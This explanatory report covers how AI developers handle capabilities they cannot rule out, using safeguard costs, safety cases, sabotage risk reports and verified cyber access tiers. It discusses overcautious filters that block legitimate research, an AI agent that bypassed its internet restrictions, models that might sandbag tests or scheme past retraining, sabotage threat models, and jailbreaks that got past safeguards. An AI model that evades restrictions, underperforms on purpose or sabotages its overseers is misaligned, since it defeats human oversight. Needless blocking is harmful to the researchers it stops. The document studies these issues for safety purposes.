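A wrong block can also disrupt urgent work. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

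Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's cybersecurity safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended. It expected them to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI gave no error rate with the warning. It had already concluded that Astra's capability was real, so these disruptions came from a warranted precaution rather than a false alarm about its capability.

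### What developers pay

Filters require substantial extra computation, but companies still use them. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of 23.7 percent, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra added a similar share to the work it covered. Better designs can reduce the extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems and finds that the most efficient one was also the hardest to defeat. That system first runs a simple check that reads signals inside the model, then uses more computationally demanding filters as a second stage.

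Staff time may be harder to find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, has said that much of the work lies outside research. Staff have to fit the filters into every product, handle complaints, decide which customers get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the model run the same filters. He thinks Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without its policy, but is unsure that the goal deserved so much of the company's effort. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

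A developer can avoid some delay by accepting more wrong blocks, or avoid some wrong blocks by accepting more delay. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have held Fable 5 back by weeks or months. It released the model sooner with a crude filter, which shifted much of the burden from the company and its other customers to biologists. It made a similar choice in cybersecurity, where it set the filters to block many requests it expected to be harmless. It used an even wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model had stronger cyber capabilities.

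Customers may leave if the filters interrupt their work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The September update described in the article was expected to cut cyber interventions by roughly 60 percent per session for some users.

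Fable's most disruptive alarm came from outside Anthropic. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It later found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Fable returned on July 1 with a filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

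That is Anthropic's account of a dispute in which it had a lot at stake. If its test results are correct, users lost access for almost three weeks because of behaviour that weaker models could match. A comparison with those models might have settled the dispute in a few days.

### Does the presumption look like crying wolf?

Karnofsky's larger objections are about the effects on a company's credibility and judgement. He points to the wide gap between failing to show that a risk is low and showing that it is high, which Anthropic calls the zone of ambiguity. Anthropic was still in this zone nine months after releasing Opus 4, and he expects such periods to be long.

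If a company pauses and calls for government action during that time, he expects that most people will think it deluded and that its rivals will find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Fewer people may listen when stronger evidence arrives.

One reply is that a pause would persuade people because a company that gives up revenue is more believable than one that only publishes warnings. Karnofsky accepts that this could be true in some future circumstances, but thinks a pause would backfire in the politics of early 2026. He treats those politics as a given, and some critics accused him of shirking responsibility for them.

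An anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* fears instead that governments will believe Anthropic's strong claims about biological danger, which the biologist says rest on poor public evidence, and will impose harsh rules on useful research. The June export controls give this fear some support, because the government acted within days on a weak alarm.

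The crying-wolf argument is much stronger for pauses than for filters. Few people outside biology noticed the filters on Opus 4, and a company that says "we could not rule this out" has not predicted an attack. Problems arise when someone presents the presumption as a finding, as Sam Altman did with GPT-5.3-Codex. In Astra's case, the alarm proved right within a month. A company can gain credibility by reporting which presumptions were confirmed, but it then has to report the false alarms too.

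### Do heavy consequences bend the verdict?

Karnofsky also argues that severe automatic consequences distort the assessment, which was part of his case for rewriting Anthropic's policy. He says he felt enormous pressure under the old rule to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Critics of flexible policies draw a different conclusion from the same pressure. They argue that a company whose judgement is distorted by high stakes will also misjudge, case by case, whether to act at all. They would keep the preset consequence but have someone with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome decide whether it applies.

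If Karnofsky is right, companies are likely to presume a capability readily when doing so is a small burden, and to resist when it would mean a pause. The cases from 2025 and 2026 partly fit this prediction.

| Case | What a "yes" would have required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, known biological weapons | Filters and security that were nearly ready | Presumed |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Refusals, monitoring and expert review | Presumed |
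| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Monitoring and identity checks | Presumed |
| Opus 4.6, help for state weapons programmes | Safeguards nobody knew how to build, or a pause | Not crossed |
| Opus 4.6, AI research | A written case about the risks of misalignment | Not crossed, with difficulty |
| Astra, Critical cybersecurity | Several weeks of partial pauses | Presumed, then confirmed |
| Anthropic's AI research in November 2026, under the new policy | A list of plans with no automatic pause | Met |

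He would predict the first four cases and the last. Anthropic announced that it had met an AI-research threshold only after it had removed the automatic pause. The Opus 4.6 decision on AI research fits his prediction poorly, because a "yes" would have required a document that Anthropic more or less wrote anyway. The clearest exception is Astra, where OpenAI presumed the capability even though doing so delayed its most important model, and then confirmed it. But by then Astra had broken into a real browser, which made it hard to conclude that the capability was absent, and OpenAI's rule let the company release the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

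The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Companies attach the heaviest consequences to the most advanced capabilities, which models are least likely to have. Anthropic still places its models below the threshold for novel biological weapons, although crossing it would now have little consequence for the company. In the summer, most researchers at METR, which had no product to delay, also leaned towards "not crossed" on the AI research threshold.

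With only seven related cases from two companies, we can't tell whether the verdicts reflect pressure or honest judgement. Karnofsky's own account is evidence that the pressure existed, and it is stronger than the table's evidence that the pressure changed any verdict. Companies could test whether it does by giving the same results to assessors who don't know what each verdict would trigger.

### What misses cost

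Blocking fewer legitimate questions can mean letting more dangerous ones through. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI executives have been reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse many biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on it. After OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons. Biology and terrorism experts later examined some of the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. Researchers at Cisco also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

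These were safeguard failures, because OpenAI already presumed that its newest models were dangerous. Failing to recognize that a model is dangerous could lead to anything from no harm, if nobody dangerous used it, to a pandemic.

It can be hard to tell whether a blocked request was a false alarm. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026), which carries an ABC report, describes five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a researcher in a country where Claude isn't available used it to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. That work could help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature or help someone create one. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not determine whether anyone had intended harm.

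Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, thinks many and perhaps all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek report that cites the journal Science. The article also says that in all five cases the users had tried to get around restrictions on access or safety. Such attempts are a good reason to ban an account, but scientists who want a tool they aren't allowed to use would make them too. Depending on who is right, anywhere from none to all five of Anthropic's cases were false alarms.

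### Why nobody can compare the two counts yet

Suppose that one in 100,000 biology requests comes from someone who means harm, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of those requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. The filter blocks 95 of them and misses 5. It also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests, more than 1,000 for every harmful one it blocks.

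A filter with this many false alarms can still be worth using. If each wrong block costs a user $1 worth of time, the filter pays for itself as long as the average catch prevents more than about $1,050 of harm. If each one costs $1,000 in lost research, the average catch has to prevent more than $1 million. Preventing a single attack could justify either figure, but blocking 95 daydreamers would not. Whether the filter is worthwhile therefore depends on the cost of each error as well as the number of errors.

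The counts are also in different units. Anthropic reports filter triggers per session and percentage reductions in fallbacks, while seconds0 counted blocks per exam question. A presumption is a single decision about a whole model, but that decision may lead to millions of correct and incorrect blocks. Wrong blocks are also easier to notice than misses, as wrongful refusals are in computer security.

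*Constitutional Classifiers++* goes further than most papers by reporting both kinds of filter error for the same systems. It gives the number of serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries while trying to defeat the filters, and the share of ordinary customer traffic refused in the first week of use. But the two figures come from different groups, and nobody knows how many of the customers resemble the testers.

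Developers could measure the filters' errors more accurately by asking outside biologists to review a random sample of blocked requests, and by planting known harmful requests in the same week's traffic to see how many get through. Finding out whether the filters were needed at all would still require another laboratory trial, with current models and enough people to detect a doubling.

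## How can a safety case be made when capability is unverified?

A developer that can't wait for another laboratory trial still has to justify releasing its model. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries justify deploying their systems with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have mostly argued, often implicitly, that their models are too weak to cause the harm in question, but they need a different argument when tests can't settle whether that is true.

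### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a beginner break into a power company". Evidence supports a claim directly, and can include test results, expert opinions or an independent check of the testers' records. Arguments connect evidence to claims, and narrow claims to broader ones.

Some arguments split a claim into parts. A developer might argue that a model poses no serious cyber risk because it can't help with any attack on a list, but this argument works only if the list is complete. Other arguments replace a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. For example, a developer might show that a model failed a set of exercises in finding software flaws, and conclude that it is bad at finding flaws in real software. This works only if the exercises are enough like the real task.

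The developer also has to write these assumptions down as "side-claims" and support them. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold despite the evidence. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this kind of argument. Writing the argument out makes it easier to find where people disagree.

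### The inability argument, step by step

An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the model being too weak to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from AISI and GovAI, provides a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The template starts with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to individual test results. The table follows one branch of it.

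| Step | Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk model** | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | Earlier research and outside experts | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| **Proxy tasks** | Failure on practice exercises shows that the model can't give this help | Expert opinion, and experiments on how well people of each skill level do | Testers under commercial pressure may pick exercises the model does badly |
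| **Test set-up** | The tests cover the ways attackers would use the model | Expert review | Attackers may use it in some other way |
| **Result** | The model scored no higher than an apprentice | Test scores and a second review of them | Testers may have made mistakes |
| **Elicitation** | The testers brought out the model's full relevant ability | Retraining, good tools and independent review of the transcripts | Attackers may have better training data, or the model may hold back |

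The developer doesn't have to test every kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest harmful ones, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That inference is weaker if some tasks that are hard for people are easy for the model.

Developers cannot test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Even this inability argument therefore depends partly on safeguards. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

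### Where the argument breaks

When testers can't rule out a capability, the inability argument usually fails at the step where the developer uses exercises as a proxy for real attacks. If the model passes the exercises, as GPT-5.3-Codex did, the developer can't use them to show inability, even though the model might still fail at real attacks. If the model fails them, the developer still has to show that the exercises were good proxies and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

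Either way, the developer has lost its support for the claim that the model is safe, but hasn't shown that the claim is false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies a safety-engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template. Under this method, a claim with an unresolved defeater is "unsupported", which is the safety-case equivalent of an undetermined capability. Every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, is then unsupported too.

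AISI thinks the template provides a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach a threshold. Evaluators then become less certain that the tests represent the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

Suppose two models score 10 and 48 percent on a set of exercises with a threshold of 50 percent. A safety case made of yes-or-no claims treats them alike because both scored below the threshold, but a small improvement in elicitation would push only the second model over it. Goemans and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested giving each claim a probability.

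### How doubt adds up

Here is an invented example with five claims from an inability argument.

| Claim | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| The developer chose the right risk models | 95 |
| The exercises are good proxies | 90 |
| The threshold score is in the right place | 90 |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | 85 |
| The recorded results are correct | 99 |

If the doubts are independent, the developer can multiply the probabilities:

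0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 0.65

A more cautious method is to subtract the sum of the doubts, 41 percent, from 100. This gives a confidence of at least 59 percent, even if the doubts are related. No single claim looks very weak, but there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the argument fails somewhere.

The chance that the model is dangerous is lower than the one-in-three chance that the argument fails, because the model may lack the capability even then. If it would have the capability in a tenth of the cases where the argument fails, the overall probability is about 3.5 percent, seven times the 0.5 percent cut-off for filters in the earlier example. For a much weaker model, the share might be one in a hundred, which gives about 0.35 percent, below the cut-off. The same chain of claims can therefore be enough to clear a weak model but not a strong one.

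Barrett and colleagues used both methods on a small part of the cyber template. They chose the branch about novel attacks, so their numbers describe a company's ability to respond, not the reliability of capability tests. The company claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. Including side-claims, the argument has seven components.

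One analysis assigned illustrative probabilities to seven components of a safety case, such as 60 percent for detecting all novel attacks within a day. Multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of about 20 percent, while adding up the doubts gave zero confidence. To reach 95 percent by multiplication, a company would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A full safety case would have many more components, and 95 percent might not be enough for a catastrophic risk.

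The hardest part was finding credible probabilities. A drill can show that staff know how to shut down a model, but not whether executives would shut down a profitable one. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in place of human experts. They first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and its probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

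They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel estimated a 66 percent chance that evaluators would bias their choice of tasks under pressure, and gave six other defeaters between 62 and 73 percent. It gave only a 19 percent chance that a model would scheme its way past retraining. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

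Every extra claim with any doubt also lowers the total, so a developer who writes down ten assumptions gets a worse score than one who makes the same assumptions without stating them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who described Assurance 2.0, think the absolute figures mean little and recommend them mainly for comparisons. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

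Comparisons can still be useful. In the five-claim example, raising confidence in the elicitation from 85 to 95 percent would increase total confidence from 65 to 72 percent. Becoming certain of the recorded results would add less than one percentage point, so the developer should spend its time on elicitation.

A separate argument for the same conclusion can help much more. If the developer also has an argument that is 90 percent likely to hold and would fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one argument holds is 1 − (0.35 × 0.10), or 96.5 percent.

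### Assuming the capability

A developer can get this separate argument from its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from three other types:

- **Control:** the AI system can't cause a catastrophe given the measures around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

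They expect developers to rely less on inability as AI systems become more powerful, and to move through the other types in roughly that order.

A developer that presumes a capability gives up the argument that the model is unable to cause harm and relies on control instead. Harm then requires both that the model has the capability and that the safeguards fail. If the safeguards hold, the safety case's conclusion is true whether or not the model has the capability. The approach is cautious because the developer doesn't count the chance that the model lacks the capability as a reason to consider it safe.

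Anthropic argued this way when it released Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company argues that its protections met the standard for a model that needed them. That standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability". The main argument about misuse has four steps:

1. According to the biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted, a model would mostly help with a weapon through repeated exchanges over a long period.
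2. An attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions.
3. The filters make such jailbreaks much harder to find, especially ones that leave the model's abilities intact.
4. When someone does find one, Anthropic can detect it through monitoring or paid bug reports and strengthen the filters within days or weeks.

Anthropic also published a table matching each requirement of its standard to the measures meant to meet it. Its testers and paid bug-hunters had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix. The company expected the first version of its protections to be imperfect.

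None of the four steps depends on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had later shown that the model was below it, the safeguards would have been unnecessary, but the argument that they were sufficient would still have been sound.

### Sabotage reports

Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for automating AI research. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so that less would depend on its judgment of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

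Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 covers cases in which an AI model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people. The report's four main claims about the model fit two of Clymer and colleagues' types of safety argument.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Type of argument |
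|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Trustworthiness |
| Tests of the model's behaviour found no evidence of such goals | Trustworthiness |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Inability |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Inability |

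Anthropic then describes its safeguards and considers eight ways sabotage could happen. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

The company doesn't think any one of its claims about the model's goals is sufficient alone. It warns against extending the first claim to all future models, because it depends on experience with a similar earlier model that was not dramatically less capable. The company's case is weaker against dangerous goals that appear only in particular situations, so it relies more on safeguards there.

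Anthropic therefore still relied on some capability judgements. It no longer needed to know whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, but it had to show that the model couldn't deceive its testers or carry out a complex plan under supervision. Those questions may be easier to answer for now, but they will probably become harder as models improve. In 2024, AISI predicted that arguments based on safeguards would usually still need some claims about what a model can't do.

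### OpenAI's safety cases

On September 28, 2026, after an AI agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to continue frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

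Under the guidelines, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). The leaders responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. These rules reduce the need to predict whether executives will act in an emergency, which is where Barrett and colleagues found a company's promises hardest to assess.

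The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines did not cover the use of models inside the company or by the public. By November 18, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was judging at each stage whether its combined protections were enough for a model's capabilities and access. During research, it relies heavily on isolating the model because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

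In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI starts with control and adds trustworthiness as evidence accumulates. Its default during research resembles a presumption of capability, except that OpenAI is uncertain about how the model will behave as well as what it can do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he doubts that even all of them together would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he distrusts attempts to make systems safe by listing risks.

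OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a wider use for such arguments. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. An advantage of perplexity is that nobody has to decide whether a model can do something dangerous before demanding a safety case. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without getting any closer to the perplexity limit.

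### What the safeguards argument leaves unverified

A developer that assumes the capability has to show that its safeguards work, which is hard for some of the same reasons that showing a model is weak is hard. Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument is structured like an inability argument, because the developer claims that users and AI systems are unable to get around the safeguards. The evidence is often that a red team, a group hired to attack the system, tried and failed. This supports the developer's claim only if the red team is about as good as real attackers.

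Suppose a red team spends 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and finds none. If the chance of success is constant from hour to hour, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the team's rate of finding jailbreaks is no more than about 0.003 an hour. At that upper limit, equally skilled attackers who spend 100,000 hours after release could find up to about 300 on average. The developer therefore also has to show that it can find and fix jailbreaks before attackers use them to do serious harm.

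Still, it can be worthwhile to rely on an unverified claim that a filter works instead of an unverified claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Finding out whether a novice can build a virus takes months of laboratory work, but testers can attack a filter on a computer every day. The developer can also learn from real attempts to get past the filter after release and repair it. A developer that wrongly concludes the model is too weak to be dangerous may have no filter to repair.

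The safeguards argument can also fail if the developer is too wrong about capability. Anthropic could make the argument for Opus 4 while unsure whether the model had crossed one capability threshold, but it still had to rule out the need for the next level of protection. The argument's first step, that an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, might not hold for a much stronger model that could give decisive help in a few answers. Anthropic listed the length of access an attacker would need among the uncertainties it would keep checking.

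Harms that nobody has modelled are a more serious problem. Anthropic's first real-time filters for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, so they would probably have done nothing to stop an unrelated kind of disaster if the model had been able to cause one. A developer that replaces an inability argument with narrow safeguards can lose broader protection, because a model that is weak at most tasks is probably also weak at dangerous tasks that nobody listed.

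Goemans and colleagues think that dealing with uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases. Monitoring helps, but Barrett and colleagues couldn't properly estimate the remaining risk from new kinds of attack that monitoring might miss, because nobody knows what those attacks would be or how much harm they would do. They suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that society can withstand harms it failed to predict. Arguments that a model is broadly trustworthy could also help, since a model that reliably refuses to cause serious harm would refuse in unfamiliar cases too. But Clymer and colleagues think that justifying the safety of advanced AI this way will probably require fundamental research advances.

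### Outside reviews

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, who can reasonably make the strongest case for their client as long as someone else argues the other side. They recommend that the writers challenge the case first, then colleagues outside the team, and finally outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. According to someone involved, it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

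METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For the 2025 pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that sabotage risk was very low, both for these models and for future models within a specified scope. A reviewer of such a claim has to check the limits of that scope as well as the evidence about the current models.

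In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in the March version, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

METR was more critical of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise that report as well.

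An inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion. METR later agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from newer models was low.

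## How are access tiers designed around unverified capability?

A developer whose safety case rests on safeguards can apply different ones to different users. For example, it can refuse to help a stranger break into a server but help a company test its own. An access tier is a level of access to a model's abilities that a developer gives users who meet set conditions.

Access tiers help a developer that may not know whether its model can do something dangerous and usually doesn't know who is asking. A security engineer checking a flaw and a thief hoping to exploit it may type the same words, so filters that are the same for everyone will obstruct the engineer if they are strict and help the thief if they are loose. Tiers let the developer restrict a capability by default, as in the fail-safe defaults of computer security, and still offer it to people who show that they have a good use for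 it.

Tiers can also reduce the cost of presuming that a model is capable. In the earlier example, filters that cost $400 million and prevented 80 percent of a $100 billion loss were worth having if the chance that the model was capable was above 0.5 percent. Suppose half of the cost comes from blocking the work of security professionals, and the developer exempts those it can vet. The filters now cost $200 million. A few impostors also get exemptions, so the filters prevent only 79 percent of the loss. The cut-off falls to $200 million / (0.79 × $100 billion), or about 0.25 percent.

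Whether the exemptions are worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. They save $200 million, but if the model is capable, the impostors add $1 billion of expected harm. At a probability of 8.7 percent, the added harm averages $87 million, which is less than the savings. Above 20 percent, it exceeds the savings unless the vetting improves. A developer that is sure its model is dangerous therefore needs much better vetting than one that merely can't rule the danger out. The example doesn't count the greater usefulness of a more capable model to defenders, which favours exemptions.

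### What users have to prove

Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals in October 2026. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its general models have filters that "block most cyber work", though anyone can still use the models to review code or patch known flaws. What the filters block depends on the model. SecurityWeek reports that any user could have Claude Opus 5 search source code for flaws, but that its filters blocked simulated attacks, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

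To get past those filters, users apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the conditions.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work allowed** | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
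| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Main proof** | Identity or business check, description of the work | Evidence of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team access doesn't allow |
| **Maximum users** | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

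A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent client document with private details removed.

Anthropic also sets rules for how approved organisations protect their accounts, because anyone who steals an account gets the access that vetting was meant to prevent. Even in the Defense tier, users need a second proof of identity at sign-in, and organisations must replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days. From December 15, that tier will no longer allow static and long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can check some of these settings itself, but for others it must largely trust the organisations.

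After approval, Anthropic normally keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Organisations can also lose access for offering the model's abilities to customers without separate approval.

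Anthropic tested each tier's filters by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage attack exercises five times each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For users without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts on the first prompt. In the Defense tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

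That is practically the same as the model's 67.6 percent success rate with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). So the Red Team filters made almost no difference on this test, and safety in that tier depends on vetting and monitoring. The results show that Anthropic can adjust its filters by tier, but not whether it admits the right people or how often the filters block Defense users' legitimate work.

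### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is mainly for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security testing.

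Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. Someone who stops using the key can lose access and have to verify their identity again. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check followed by a suitability review. Red requires separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires a further approval.

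After a company is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects before the filters loosen for them. The rest of the company's work stays under the standard safeguards. The company may use Daybreak only for its own security work, and having a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

At the end of November, OpenAI listed the following access for its recent models.

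| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for workspaces that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
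| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Astra has moved down the tiers more slowly than OpenAI first suggested. In September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical in cybersecurity and planned a general release with limits on security work. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Nearly three months after the release, most Blue users still had the standard safeguards on Astra, and OpenAI said it was working on the change. The delay fits the arithmetic above, since OpenAI had gone from presuming that Astra was dangerous to concluding that it was, and Blue has the lighter checks.

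OpenAI also has, in effect, a tier below the standard one. Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and OpenAI's monitoring of those accounts uses more context to catch abuse. This lets the company act on suspicion without banning anyone, but a researcher it wrongly flags gets less help than a newcomer it knows nothing about.

### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

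Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable security model, only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

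The restricted release also produced evidence about what the model could do. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in real software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. A developer that first gives vetted users a model whose capability is undetermined can learn from their results before deciding whether to give others access.

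Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on June 2. A week later it split the model into two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that send most biology and security questions to an older model, and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5 with the security filters lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public version.

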